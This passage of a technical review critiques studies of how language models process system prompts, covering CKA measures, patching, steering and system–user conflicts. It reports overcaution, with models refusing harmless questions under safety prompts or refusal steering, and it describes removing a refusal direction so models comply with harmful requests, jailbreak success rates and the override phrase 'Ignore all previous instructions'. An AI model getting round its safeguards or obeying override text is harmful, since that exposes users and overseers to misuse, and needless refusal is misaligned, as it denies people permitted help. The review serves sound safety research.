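| Safety | "Always prioritize user safety. If unsure, err on the side of caution." | 7.3% | 9.2 |
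| Minimal | "You are a helpful assistant." | 4.9% | 9.7 |

The gap between persona and safety prompts also appeared in larger models, with 81.5% for personas against 9.1% for safety prompts in Llama-3.1-70B, and 33.0% against 5.1% in Qwen-2.5-72B. Prompt length doesn't explain the gap, since the safety prompts averaged 15.0 tokens and the persona prompts 13.8. Among the personas, the Shakespearean actor had the deepest penetration (61.2%) and the kindergarten teacher the shallowest (36.2%). Usama and Chang suggest that the change grows with the distance between the requested style and the model's usual one.

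To justify the threshold of 0.95, they compared runs under identical prompts and found an average CKA of 0.997 with a standard deviation of 0.003. They say the threshold is about 300 standard deviations below that average, but by their own figures it is about 16, since (0.997 − 0.95) / 0.003 ≈ 16. That is still a wide margin, and the models' rank order hardly changed when they moved the threshold between 0.90 and 0.99. But the threshold can miss weak effects, because a layer with a CKA of 0.97 counts as unchanged even though it is nine standard deviations below the average.

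Ordinary CKA also tends towards 1 when there are few tokens and many dimensions, whatever the vectors contain. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe, 2024) gives an approximation that comes to d / (d + n + 1) for two unrelated sets of random vectors with n tokens and d dimensions each. For 20 tokens and 4,096 dimensions, that is 0.995, well above the threshold. The distortion is probably smaller in practice, because a model's vectors are far from random, but it still makes small changes hard to detect with short queries. Murphy and colleagues recommend a debiased version of CKA. Usama and Chang give the ordinary formula.

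### Differences between models

Overall penetration ranged from 3.6% in Qwen-2.5-1.5B (1 of 28 layers) to 68.8% in OLMo-2-7B (22 of 32). In the 14 smaller models, each overall figure corresponds to a whole number of layers, so Usama and Chang seem to have averaged CKA over the prompts before counting layers. For the category figures, they counted layers separately for each prompt. The 14 overall figures average 33% and the five category figures average 27%, so a model's overall score isn't directly comparable with a category's.

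Model size has no consistent effect on penetration. In the Qwen-2.5 family, penetration rose from 3.6% at 1.5 billion parameters to 18.8% at 14 billion, then levelled off at about 20%. In the Llama family, it rose from 35.7% at 3 billion to 64.2% at 70 billion, though the 8-billion model in between was Nvidia's Nemotron-Nano, which had different training. In Gemma-2, it was almost the same at 2 billion and 9 billion.

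Some of the variation may come from chat templates. Gemma models have no native support for system prompts, as *COSMIC* (2025) also notes, while Qwen models have had a short default system prompt. If the template inserted that default in the no-prompt runs, the Qwen comparison was between two system prompts, which would lower its penetration. Usama and Chang acknowledge that template conventions confound comparisons between models, but not those within a model.

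Usama and Chang also located the steepest fall in CKA from one layer to the next. They call Mistral-7B and InternLM-2.5-7B early integrators because the fall was in the first 6% of the network. They call Phi-3.5, Gemma-2, OLMo-2 and the Qwen models below 72 billion parameters late integrators because it was in the last 6%. These labels don't necessarily mark where the instruction enters the computation. In OLMo-2-7B, the steepest fall was in one of the last two layers, but 22 layers were below the threshold, so at least 20 had changed substantially before that fall.

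Models with deeper penetration also tended to vary their answers more between system prompts. Usama and Chang scored how much the wording of each model's answers differed between the 20 prompts, and this score had a rank correlation of 0.761 with penetration across the 17 models. Without the format prompts, which change the wording almost by definition, the correlation was 0.645. This supports using penetration as a rough guide to which models respond strongly to system prompts. However, each data point averages one model's results over every kind of prompt, so the correlation doesn't test whether safety prompts rank below persona prompts.

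### The probe and the patching test

In the phrase "seen but not deeply acted upon", the evidence for "seen" comes from a probe. Usama and Chang trained a classifier at each layer of the 14 smaller models to identify a prompt's category from the difference between the vectors with and without the prompt. Accuracy averaged 97.8% and was above 85% in every layer, compared with 21% for guessing.

But the 1,900 samples came from only 19 prompts, each paired with the same 100 queries. Usama and Chang describe five-fold cross-validation over the samples but don't mention keeping each prompt's samples in the same fold. With a random split, about 80 samples from every prompt would be in the training set and 20 in the test set. The classifier could then succeed by recognising the 19 prompts, without learning anything that safety prompts have in common. Testing it on prompts left out of training would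 show whether it had. *Probing then Editing Response Personality of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that information about the requested personality was low in the first layers, rose quickly in roughly layers 5 to 12 and then levelled off, so not every kind of instruction is equally easy to detect in the first layers.

They then used activation patching to test whether the layers with low CKA affect behaviour. They ran ten coding queries with a system prompt and replaced the vectors in five layers with those from the no-prompt run. They did this once for the five layers with the lowest CKA and once for the five with the highest, and measured the change in the share of output lines that looked like code. Patching the low-CKA layers changed this share more in 16 of the 17 models.

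This is partly built into the test, because where CKA is high, the two runs' vectors are usually similar and exchanging them does little. The depth of the patch also affects the result. After a patch in an early layer, attention can copy the instruction from the system prompt again, but a patch in the last layers comes close to exchanging the answer itself. In late integrators, the low-CKA layers probably include some of those last layers. The test measured only code formatting, so it doesn't show which layers a model needs to follow an instruction to refuse.

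CKA can also fall with little change in function. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) describes language models that learned to lower their CKA with another model while their predictions stayed much the same. Both low and high CKA scores are therefore weak evidence of whether a prompt has restructured the computation.

### Personas measured in other ways

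Personas also involve large changes when measured by other methods. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, had three models play 275 roles, such as a jester or an oracle, with five system prompts for each. They averaged each model's middle-layer vectors over its responses and looked for the main directions in which the roles differed. Between 4 and 19 directions explained 70% of the variation between roles. In ordinary chat responses, the components of this "persona space" accounted for 19.4% to 33.6% of the total variance. CKA is most sensitive to high-variance directions like these, so the choice of measure may explain part of the gap between persona and safety prompts.

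The depth at which personas are clearest varies less than the penetration scores suggest. *PersonaManifold* (2026) used about 2,000 personas as system prompts, subtracted each model's vectors for a neutral prompt from its vectors for the personas, and selected the layer that worked best on 200 held-out personas. In all three models, that layer was between 12 and 16. These layers worked best for one method of representing personas, though, and other layers may contain much the same information.

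Only part of a persona's effect on the answer passes through the vectors that such studies record. *As X, Do Y* (2026) removed a long persona description from a prompt and inserted the vector that the full prompt would have produced at the last token. The paper measured how far the model's predictions for the next ten tokens were from its predictions with the full description. The median distance was 3.05 without the inserted vector and 2.64 with it, so even the correct vector reduced the distance by only about 13%. Inserting predicted vectors in several layers at once did no better. The model needed to attend to the persona text again as it wrote, which measuring only the input tokens can't capture.

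The same persona can also have very different effects when researchers use steering instead of a system prompt. *Persona Non Grata* (2026) tested a conscientious and agreeable persona on harmful requests in Llama-3.1-8B. The persona left the model about as safe as usual when it was a system prompt, but when the researchers steered the model towards the same traits, attacks succeeded 81.8% of the time, the highest rate of any persona on that model. A large movement along a persona direction therefore doesn't reliably predict what the corresponding system prompt would do.

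### Safety prompts on harmless queries

A safety prompt rarely calls for a different answer to a harmless question. "You must always refuse requests related to violence, hacking, or illegal activities" doesn't affect the answer to a geography question, while the prompt to play a Shakespearean actor should change every answer. A model that obeyed both prompts perfectly would therefore have high penetration for the actor prompt and low penetration for the safety prompt. Domain prompts, which are relevant to only some general questions, had an intermediate score. Usama and Chang recognise that safety prompts concern only "a narrow class of requests", but they still treat the low score as a sign of shallow processing.

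Testing a refusal instruction that covers all requests would separate the two explanations. *COSMIC* used a system prompt that orders the model to answer every request with the same sentence of refusal, and its example model refused to name the three primary colours. If such a prompt had low penetration on the 100 general queries, that would mean refusal instructions have only a small effect on CKA even when the model follows them. If it had high penetration, the ordinary safety prompts probably scored low because those queries gave the model nothing to refuse.

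Usama and Chang compared the CKA profiles over the layers for three restrictive prompts and for a permissive one, "You have no restrictions. Answer any question freely." The restrictive and permissive profiles had an average correlation of 0.997, from which Usama and Chang concluded that the opposite instructions use the same computational pathways. But CKA against a baseline measures how far the vectors have moved, not in which direction, so two prompts that pushed the model in opposite directions could have identical profiles. The profiles may also look alike because some layers are more sensitive to any added text. In addition, the permissive prompt is one of the four in the safety category, so the 7.3% isn't purely a figure for restrictions.

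A signed measure could distinguish system prompts that increase a trait from those that reduce it. *Neural Transparency* (2025) scores a system prompt by projecting the vector at its last token onto the trait's direction. The score is positive if the prompt increases the trait and negative if it reduces it. For safety prompts, the obvious candidate is the direction associated with refusal.

### The refusal direction

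Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, studied 13 open chat models with 1.8 billion to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they took the difference between the average vectors for 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, at every layer and every template token just after the instruction. Each difference gave a direction, and they kept the one that controlled refusal best in validation tests. Removing that direction from every layer and token made the models stop refusing most harmful requests, while adding it at one layer made them refuse harmless ones. Gemma-7B, for instance, declined to list the health benefits of yoga, saying it could be "dangerous and potentially harmful".

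CKA would not detect this edit at the layer where it is made. Arditi and colleagues added the same vector at every token, and centring removes anything all tokens share, so the CKA between the vectors just before and just after the edit is exactly 1. Later layers might diverge as they process the shifted vectors, but a change that turns an answer into a refusal can begin with no penetration. Usama and Chang predict that steering should produce deeper penetration than any system prompt, but this prediction fails at the edited layer when the same vector is added at every token.

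They did compute one measure that might have detected such a shift, the cosine similarity between the two runs' vectors. It had almost no correlation with CKA (0.03), which they considered unsurprising because cosine similarity doesn't compare relations between tokens. But if they calculated it without centring, it would respond to a uniform shift, and its disagreement with CKA would be a reason to re-examine the safety prompts.

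Refusal involves more than one direction. *Minionese* (2026) summarises two studies from 2025. Wollschläger and colleagues found families of directions that can control refusal. Zhao and colleagues separated a direction for harmfulness, found at the instruction's tokens, from one for refusal, found at the tokens after it. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 11 kinds of refusal, including those based on safety and those due to a missing capability. Each kind had its own direction, but steering along any of them produced a similar trade-off between justified and unjustified refusals.

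Refusal begins to arise before the end of the network, contrary to what Usama and Chang suggest when they describe safety prompts as late-stage filters. *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't* (2025) found that, in early layers, the vectors for harmful prompts were already closer to the refusal direction than those for benign prompts. The similarity then grew steadily up to the layer from which the researchers had taken the direction.

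### Safety prompts on harmful requests

Before the penetration study, Zheng, Yin and colleagues had tested safety prompts on requests where those prompts matter (*On Prompt-Driven Safeguarding for Large Language Models*, 2024). They wrote 100 harmful and 100 harmless questions in matched pairs, such as how to construct a false narrative and how to construct a sturdy bridge. They gave the questions to eight 7-billion-parameter models with and without three safety prompts and plotted the top layer's vectors at the last input token.

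The models already separated harmful from harmless questions without a safety prompt, and adding one didn't noticeably improve the separation. The safety prompts moved both groups in similar directions, generally towards more refusal. With Llama-2's official safety prompt, Orca-2 complied with 2% of harmful questions, down from 54%, and the first version of Mistral-7B-Instruct complied with 20%, down from 65%. Refusals of harmless questions also rose, from 4% to 21% in Llama-2.

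Zheng and colleagues looked only at the top layer, so their plots can't show where the shift began. The plots do show why the two studies could reach such different conclusions. Zheng and colleagues compared one token across many questions, which made a shift common to all the questions easy to see. Usama and Chang compared the tokens within one question, where a shift common to all the tokens disappears.

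Behavioural tests on newer models fit the same account. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, tested 13 models on safe and unsafe requests under eight kinds of system prompt. They used two quantities from signal detection theory, which separates the ability to tell two things apart from the readiness to say yes. With H for the share of unsafe requests that a model refuses, F for the share of safe requests that it refuses, and z for the inverse of the normal distribution function:

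d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

A higher d′ means that refusals distinguish better between safe and unsafe requests, while a lower c means more refusals of both. The average c was 0.302 with prompts that stressed refusal and 0.553 with prompts that stressed answering, and it was lower with the refusal prompts in every model. At a d′ of 2.4, close to the overall average, a model would refuse about 82% of unsafe requests and 7% of safe ones with the refusal prompts, and about 74% and 4% with the answering prompts. The kind of prompt had a much weaker and less consistent effect on d′. Clearer instructions lowered c further but didn't significantly change d′.

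An equal push towards refusal on every request would produce this pattern, though we can't tell from behaviour alone whether the models work that way. The estimates for the three proprietary models are also rough, because Gupta and Tanwisuth tested each of them on only 28 to 30 requests. The prompts had a modest effect, so Usama and Chang may be right that safety prompts are a weak form of control. But that weakness is about how much the refusal rate changes, which penetration on harmless queries doesn't measure.

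System prompts can also work without the refusal direction. Arditi and colleagues edited several models' weights so that no layer could write to that direction, then tested the models on 159 harmful requests. Attacks on the edited Llama-2-7B succeeded 79.9% of the time without its default system prompt, which contains explicit safety rules, and 22.6% of the time with it. In Llama-2-70B, the prompt reduced the rate from 62.9% to 4.4%. Because the edit removed the direction, the prompt must have acted at least partly through something else. The edited Qwen models behaved much the same with and without their default prompt, which is minimal. Further tests suggested that the prompts' wording accounts for only part of the difference between the Llama and Qwen families.

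The proposed explanation of jailbreaks has little direct support. Usama and Chang ran no adversarial attacks and didn't test whether models with deeper safety penetration resist them better. Other work suggests a gap between recognising harm and refusing it. *HARC* (2026) found that the harmfulness and refusal directions diverge most in the late layers of Llama-3.1-8B, and it hypothesises that some jailbreaks suppress the refusal signal while the harm signal may remain. In *SafeDepth* (2026), a probe at layer 20 classified 62 of 200 harmful prompts as dangerous even though the model then gave a harmful answer. Skipping a single later layer sometimes turned a refusal into compliance. These models registered the harm in the user's request but failed to act on it, whereas Usama and Chang describe a similar failure with the safety rule in a system prompt.

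## Where an instruction is read and passed on to the answer

Pola and Balasubramanian studied three Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. In each, they measured the onset, the layer after which patching an instruction's own tokens no longer changes the answer. Their results are good evidence that information passes from the instruction's tokens to other tokens by that layer, but much weaker evidence that the model starts carrying out the instruction there.

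### Swapping the keyword

The key-value prompt begins with two entries, "glyph: sigma" and "fruit: orange". A rule then tells the model to return the value of the requested field. The next line names the field ("glyph" in the base prompt, "fruit" in the source prompt), and the prompt ends by asking for a one-word answer. In a second task, one person wants to go to the park and another to the river, and the question names one of the two places. A third task asks for the first or last letter of a word such as "moonlight".

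The researchers calculated the flip rate for each layer, counting a pair only if the patched base run gave the source prompt's answer. When they patched the keyword, the rate was high from the early layers up to a certain depth and then fell close to zero. This happened in every task and model, though the depth varied. To locate the drop, they fitted a step to each curve. With f(ℓ) for the flip rate at layer ℓ, the fit chooses the layer k that minimises

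Σ over ℓ ≤ k of (f(ℓ) − mean up to k)² + Σ over ℓ > k of (f(ℓ) − mean after k)²

with at least two layers on each side. The onset is k, the last layer before the break.

Such a fit returns a layer even if the curve has no sharp drop. For example, an eight-layer model with flip rates of 1, 1, 1, 0.9, 0.4, 0.1, 0 and 0 has its onset at layer 4, although patches at layer 5 still flip 40% of the answers. A curve that fell in equal steps from 1 to 0 would have the same onset. The average flip rates before and after the break are 0.98 and 0.13 for the first curve, but 0.79 and 0.21 for the second. An onset therefore means little without these averages, which Pola and Balasubramanian also calculated.

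The line asking for a one-word answer would have been a more useful control than the unchanged entries, because its tokens come after the keyword and could carry the field name part of the way to the answer.

Patches at the final token, which began to work shortly after onset in the 8-billion-parameter model, never reached the keyword's peak flip rate. This is odd because the two peaks should be equal. Replacing the keyword's vector before the first layer is equivalent to running the source prompt, and replacing the final token's vector after the last layer must also produce the source run's next token, because that prediction depends on nothing else. Information passing through other tokens could lower the final token's flip rate in the middle layers, but not after the last one. Perhaps the chat template added more tokens after the patched one, or some answers took more than one token.

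### What the onset marks

Pola and Balasubramanian take the near-zero flip rates after onset to mean that the model has "parsed and internalized the instruction" and is now carrying it out. The drop shows that later layers can choose between the two answers without the keyword's own vectors, but the model could have started the task before or after onset.

The lookup could start earlier because the entries come before the keyword. Attention at the token "glyph" can copy "sigma" from the list to the keyword's position, and the model would then pass on the answer itself instead of a request to look it up. These patches can't distinguish the two possibilities because the prompts in each pair have the same entries, but a source prompt with different entries could. If it listed "fruit: mango" and asked for "fruit", a patched base run that answered "orange" would show that the keyword's vector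 carried the field name, while "mango" would show that it already carried the value.

The model could also start applying the instruction later, after storing it at some token between the keyword and the answer. *Patches of Nonlinearity* (2026) traced causal paths from the tokens of an instruction to the answer. More of the high-ranking paths generally started at the token that closed the instruction than at any other. The exception was a task about whether animals can fly, where the instruction had two sentences and the most paths started at the first full stop. If a model stores an instruction at its closing punctuation, patches at the keyword could stop working before the model has applied the instruction.

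The same shift occurs in text with no instruction. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) used sentences such as "the linguist will see the student", followed by a passive version with the last word missing. Patching changed the model's prediction of the missing word when applied at the subject in early layers and at the final token in late ones. Transformers generally seem to move information this way to the position where they predict the next word, so the shape of the curves can't show that a model has begun to follow an instruction.

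The two-hop tasks don't settle the matter either. In one prompt, the model is given a record with a colour (indigo) and an animal (camel) and has to answer with the first letter of the selected field's value. The onset was at about the same depth as in the one-step tasks, so Pola and Balasubramanian conclude that extra steps don't move the instruction deeper. But the two prompts in a pair differ only in the selected field. The first-letter instruction is the same in both, so the patches can't show where the model reads it.

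Another method, blocking attention to part of the prompt from a chosen layer upwards, can separate the steps. *Where does In-context Translation Happen in Large Language Models* (2024) blocked all attention to the translation examples in this way, with the written instruction also blocked, left visible or removed. *Internal Chain-of-Thought* (2025) applied this masking to tasks made of several subtasks, which the models had to infer from examples, and found that different layers were responsible for different subtasks.

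A system prompt also differs from these test prompts in ways that could affect the depth at which it takes hold. In the key-value task, the rule stays the same and the patch changes only the field it applies to. The test instructions are short, nothing contradicts them, and they come after the material they refer to, within the same prompt. A system prompt normally comes before the user's message, so its tokens can't carry an answer looked up in that message. The model must also apply the system prompt throughout an answer that may run to hundreds of tokens.

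### Reading the system message while writing

The onset describes how an instruction reaches the first token of an answer. For longer answers, the best evidence comes from *Composable Soft-Prompt Distillation of RL Experts* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026). The system message held a learned "soft prompt" of 256 vectors, trained to make a model imitate a version of itself with further training in mathematics. The researchers blocked selected tokens from attending to the soft prompt and measured how much closer it still brought the model's predictions to those of the further-trained version.

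The soft prompt kept 80% of its effect when only the response tokens could attend to it, and 33% when only the input tokens could. These add up to more than 100%, so the two routes must partly duplicate each other. The response tokens read the soft prompt mainly in the earlier of the layers that can attend to the whole text. Different response tokens also took different information from it. When the researchers replaced what each one read at layer 5 with the average for all of them, the remaining effect fell from 80% to 28%.

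In this case, the model kept drawing on the system message as it wrote, rather than passing the instruction on once before the answer began. The result comes from one soft prompt and has no confidence intervals. The soft prompt also didn't behave much like text, closing 86.8% of the gap to the further-trained version, while written instructions to check intermediate results closed at most 2.1%. The persona experiment in *As X, Do Y* suggests the same conclusion for ordinary text, since inserting the right vector at the last token did little to replace the persona description.

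Most experiments with written system messages haven't measured where the instruction is read and passed on. Usama and Chang exchanged several layers at once instead of following the instruction from token to token. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used two prompts that differed only in the system instruction, one asking for step-by-step reasoning and the other for just the answer. But it moved vectors from the generated reasoning to the last prompt token, so it can't show at which layer the system instruction's own tokens stop mattering.

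A token may still get information from text it is blocked from attending to. *Ask Twice, Look Twice* (2026), a study of models that process images and text, blocked attention from the answer token to the question. Punctuation and other tokens in between already carried some information from the question, and the answer token could still read them. Blocking therefore measures what direct attention adds to this indirect access.

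It helps to combine blocking with patching, as *Deneb-Vritra* (Khan, P and Shaik, 2026) does on Laya, a 28-layer model that scores answer options instead of writing text. Each option has a name, a description and a marker token where the model computes its score. When the researchers attached the names to the wrong descriptions, one version of Laya followed the name in 66.9% of 320 questions. Blocking attention from the markers to the names in layers 14 to 17 reduced this to 16.2%, while accuracy with the original names stayed at about 90%. Patching the markers with vectors from the original run undid the effect of the swap from layer 16 onwards. Both methods point to a depth well beyond the first third of the network, although the researchers had predicted it would fall within that third. These layer numbers don't carry over to chat models, because Laya's tokens can attend to later text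 and option names aren't instructions, but the same pair of tests would work on a system message.

### The heads and neurons involved

The idea that a model condenses a task into a vector it can pass along comes from research on prompts with worked examples. Hendel, Geva and Globerson described these "task vectors" in *In-context learning creates task vectors* (2023). In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2024), Todd and colleagues built similar vectors from the outputs of a small set of attention heads. According to *From Compression to Expression* (2025), task vectors become more accurate through the earlier layers, as the model extracts the task from the examples.

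Language models seem to process written instructions and examples with partly different components. *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?* (2025) extracted function vectors from both. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the attention heads that produced the two kinds of vectors overlapped only in part.

Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Patching*, tried to separate the parts of a network that pass an instruction on from those where training had stored the ability to follow it. They compared Llama base models with their instruction-tuned versions on six tasks from IFEval, a benchmark of instructions that a program can check, such as avoiding commas or writing in capital letters. For each task they averaged the difference between the tuned model's vectors with and without the instruction, at one layer and token. This gave a direction v. They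 then copied the weights of a single component c, either an attention head or a neuron (one unit of the feed-forward part), from the tuned model into the base model and calculated

E(c) = average of [s(base with c's tuned weights) − s(base)] / [s(tuned) − s(base)]

where s is the similarity between a model's vector and v. A score of 1 would mean that one component closes the whole gap. For comparison, they also patched only the component's output from the tuned model and left the weights alone.

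On the capital-letters task in Llama-3.2-3B, output patching identified mainly attention heads in the middle layers, while weight patching identified mainly neurons in shallow layers. Disabling a few of the heads sharply reduced performance, but restoring only those heads in the base model recovered little of it, and restoring the shallow neurons recovered much more. The important heads also attended more to instruction tokens than the same heads in the base model did. Sun and colleagues conclude that shallow neurons form features of the instruction, middle heads collect them and pass them on, and later neurons turn the result into words.

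The order is similar for personas. *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching* (2025) found the largest effects in feed-forward layers 1 to 3 and attention layers 9 to 11. In *Steering at the Source* (2026), the direction for an "evil" persona changed sharply at one attention layer (layer 20 in a Qwen model and layer 14 in a Llama model) and then stayed constant.

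Sun and colleagues' division between early and late parts is partly a matter of definition, because they counted everything before the layer of v as forming the instruction and everything after it as executing it. Their method also finds only what instruction tuning changed, so a head that already read instructions well in the base model would score low. For heads, they copied the weights that determine what a head looks for and how it writes its result, but not the ones that determine what it copies, which could make heads look less important than they are. The contrast between heads and shallow neurons is still informative, because the methods for both used the same target.

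There is little sign of a general set of instruction-reading heads. The most important heads and neurons overlapped only slightly between the six tasks, and restoring the neurons for one task usually helped most on that task. Sun and colleagues chose these six because the other IFEval tasks gave directions too weak to use. Their rankings of individual neurons are also less certain in larger models. Testing every neuron exactly in the 13-billion-parameter model took about 20 days, so they relied on a gradient approximation that took 28 seconds. The approximation found 80% of the top 1,000 neurons in the 3-billion-parameter model but only 49% in the largest.

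High attention to an instruction is weak evidence that a particular head matters. *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers* (2026) found that, in trained models, much of the attention to a prompt goes to its first token and to delimiters, which carry no information specific to that prompt. In Laya, the amount of attention to option names predicted which layers mattered (rank correlation 0.73) but not which heads (0.01). Disabling any one head changed the result by at most 8.8 percentage points.

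Disabling attention heads can also give misleading results. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) found five heads in GPT-2 small, an early 12-layer model, whose removal had larger effects than matched controls on new data, but it could not firmly establish that they were specific to the task. Claims about a band of layers therefore have better support than claims about individual heads.

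### Increasing attention to the instruction

If attention carries the instruction to the answer, increasing it should make the instruction more effective. Guardieiro, Khare and colleagues (2025), in *Instruction Following by Principled Boosting Attention of Large Language Models*, added a constant B to the attention scores of all instruction tokens, in every head and layer, before the model converted the scores into weights. If the instruction had a share p of a head's attention, its new share is

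p′ = p·e^B / (p·e^B + 1 − p)

With e^B = 5, for example, a share of 10% becomes 36%. A head that gives the instruction almost no attention hardly changes, so researchers can use the method without first finding the right heads.

In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, boosting raised the success rate from 0.693 to 0.880 for instructions to express an emotion and from 0.860 to 0.925 for persona instructions. The persona gain is less certain because the 95% intervals overlap slightly. Question answering stayed at 0.625. Evidently, the model had been following the emotion instructions less often than it could, even with nothing in the prompt opposing them.

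Too much attention to the instruction makes a model neglect the user's question. *Spotlight Your Instructions* (Venkateswaran and Contractor, 2025) proposed raising the instruction's share of attention to a set minimum whenever it fell below that level. In Guardieiro and colleagues' comparison, this method scored even higher on emotions (0.927) but lower than the plain instruction on personas (0.790). With the minimum set at 40%, a model told to sound sad while defining art wrote about its sadness instead of art.

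Because the boost applied to every layer, these results can't show which layers read the instruction. Boosting attention in a few layers at a time could show this, and it would also test the onset. If the model has finished using the instruction's tokens by the onset, extra attention to them in later layers should have little effect on the first word of the answer, though it might still help with the rest.

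### Steering in the last layer

In *SAIF*, He, Zhao and colleagues (2025) got their best steering results at the top of the network. They used sparse autoencoders to find features that became active when a prompt contained a given instruction, which they worded in six ways. They left the instruction out and added the 15 most consistent features to the vector at the last token. On translation into French, Gemma-2-2b reached an accuracy of 0.64 with steering in layer 25, its last, and 0.33 with steering in layer 24. Steering in layers 21 to 23 failed and tended to produce repetitive, irrelevant text.

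These are "loose" scores, which count answers that show some grasp of the task even if they don't complete it. Under the strict standard, last-layer steering succeeded in only 23% of cases. One answer that passed the loose standard contained the words "French translation" in a garbled sentence that was mostly English.

The features help explain why the last layer worked best. One of the strongest there directly raises the scores of "French", "France" and "Paris" as the next word. At layer 22, the closest feature covered several languages, including English, Spanish and Hindi. No attention follows the last layer, so an edit there can't change how the model processes the sentence when predicting the next word. It can only make some words more likely than others. That may be enough to start a French sentence, which the model can then continue from the words already written.

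Steering can therefore work in a late layer even when the onset is earlier, because the onset concerns only the instruction's own tokens. In *SAIF* there was no instruction to pass on, and in the toy network steering likewise worked at a token the instruction had not yet reached. The same model could have its onset halfway through its layers and still respond to steering towards French words in the last layer.

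Steering sometimes works better before the last layer. When Sun and colleagues added their task directions to the base version of Llama-3.2-3B, performance recovered most when they added them in the middle-to-late layers. Guardieiro and colleagues also tested conventional steering in layers 13 to 18 of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and the best methods raised the success rate on emotions from 0.043 to 0.527. The failures below layer 24 in *SAIF* may therefore be due to its choice of features, or to a steering strength that didn't suit those layers.

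Late layers can also use the system prompt itself if they have a suitable connection to it. *System-Prompt Anchoring with Cross-Attention Layers* (2026) fed the system prompt into a model again through extra attention blocks. In a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the best position for these blocks depended on the task, but later positions generally worked well.

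## Where a conflict between system and user is settled

When a system prompt and a user give opposite instructions, the answer shows which one the model followed. Researchers can look for the layer where this outcome becomes predictable, or where an edit can change it. Two studies did this on Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers. In one, the outcome was readable by about layer 10, while the most accurate probe in the other was at layer 26. Neither number marks the layer where the model settles the conflict. A steering experiment at layer 12 is better evidence that the middle layers matter, though it covers only four conflicts.

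### How often the system prompt wins

In *Control Illusion*, Geng, Li and colleagues (2026) gave six models everyday tasks, such as writing a blog post about a trip to Japan, with two instructions that can't both be met. For example, one might require English and the other French, or one at least 300 words and the other fewer than 50. The models complied 75% to 91% of the time when the prompt contained only one of the instructions. When the system message contained one and the user message contained the other, they followed the system message on average in only 9.6% to 45.8% of cases, depending on the model. The rate for the 8-billion-parameter Llama was 10.1%. Adding "You must always follow this constraint" to the system message often helped, but the highest rate on the simple prompts was still only 63.8%, from GPT-4o.

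The models' default tendencies explain part of this. All six tended to write in lowercase rather than capitals, use more sentences rather than fewer, and leave keywords out rather than include them. A model with such a tendency will seem to obey whichever source's instruction matches what it would have written anyway.

Models followed instructions backed by a claim of social authority more often than instructions in the system message. Geng and colleagues put two conflicting instructions in the user message and attributed one to a majority of experts and the other to a minority. Among answers that satisfied exactly one instruction, GPT-4o-mini followed the majority's 77.8% of the time, compared with 47.5% for the system message's instruction in the ordinary test of system against user. For Qwen-7B, the figures were 65.8% and 14.4%.

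Newer models do much better. McCauley, Kan and Martin (2026), in *IH-Benchmark*, tested 32 model configurations for the security company HiddenLayer and found average compliance of 84.6% in system–user conflicts. The 12 models they discuss in detail ranged from 60.4% for Qwen 3 235B to 98.3% for GPT 5.4. Their conflicts also include restrictions on tools, topics and disclosure, so these figures aren't directly comparable with the earlier ones. On a shared set of cases, average compliance rose from 78.3% to 93.2% when the system prompt also ruled out attempts to override it. The older Llama model that researchers have examined most closely is therefore useful for studying failure, but a poor guide to how often current models follow the system prompt.

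### What the system message adds

A low compliance rate doesn't show what the model does with the system label. It might ignore the label and simply favour the later instruction, for example. Balp-Straffon and colleagues separated these possibilities with a same-channel control. They wrote 41 pairs of opposing instructions that a program can check, and tested each pair once with one instruction in the system message and once with both in the user message. Their measure, the System Authority Delta, is

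SAD = (compliance with the system instruction) − (compliance with the same instruction when both are in the user message)

A positive value means that moving the instruction into the system message made it more effective. All eight models followed the instructions at least 94% of the time when nothing conflicted with them, so little of the difference comes from models being unable to follow them.

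| Effect of the system message | Models and SAD |
|---|---|
| More compliance | Gemma-4-31B +0.45, gpt-oss-20b +0.20, Gemma-4-E4B +0.19 |
| Little change | Gemma-3-27B +0.02, Gemma-4-E2B −0.03 |
| Less compliance | Qwen2.5-7B −0.15, Llama-3.3-70B −0.26, Llama-3.1-8B −0.29 |

Since compliance can't be below zero, Llama-3.1-8B must have followed the instruction at least 29% of the time when it was in the user message. Moving it to the system message made it less effective. That needn't mean the model treats system text as unimportant, because besides changing the instruction's label, the move separates it from the competing instruction and from the user's task, and either separation could reduce its influence.

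Other results suggest that the label does matter in some models. A system prompt with a claim of "absolute priority over any user input" raised gpt-oss-20b's compliance by 27 percentage points compared with a plain one, but had almost no effect on Llama-3.1-8B. When the user's instruction began with "Ignore all previous instructions", compliance fell to 2% or less in both Llama models but didn't collapse in the three models with a clearly positive SAD.

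A model can notice a conflict and still settle it incorrectly. Gemma-3-27B commented on the contradiction in 34.3% of its responses, yet the system message made almost no difference to which instruction it followed. Gemma-4-31B, which had the largest positive SAD, commented on the contradiction in only 4.1%. In the tests by Geng and colleagues, the smaller Llama pointed out 15.9% of the conflicts but still followed the user in half of those cases.

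### When the outcome becomes readable

In *Who is In Charge?*, Siqi Zeng expanded Geng and colleagues' benchmark to 120,000 prompts and ran them through Llama-3.1-8B. At each layer, Zeng trained a probe on the vector at the final prompt token to predict whether the response would follow the system, the user or neither. The probes' score rose steeply through the early layers, levelled off around layer 10 and dropped slightly after its peak. The score exceeded 0.89 for every kind of conflict. Zeng concluded that the model quickly forms a representation of its decision.

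Layer 10 is the "elbow" of the curve, the point where the slope has fallen below a set fraction of its maximum and stays low. The probe stops improving much there, so some of the information was already readable in earlier layers.

A score of 0.89 is also less impressive here than an ordinary AUROC of 0.89, because Zeng pooled the three outcomes into one micro-averaged score. A classifier can raise that score just by favoring the most common outcome. If 80% of responses followed the user, 10% the system and 10% neither, a classifier that assigned those same three probabilities to every prompt would score 0.85 without using any information about the particular conflict.

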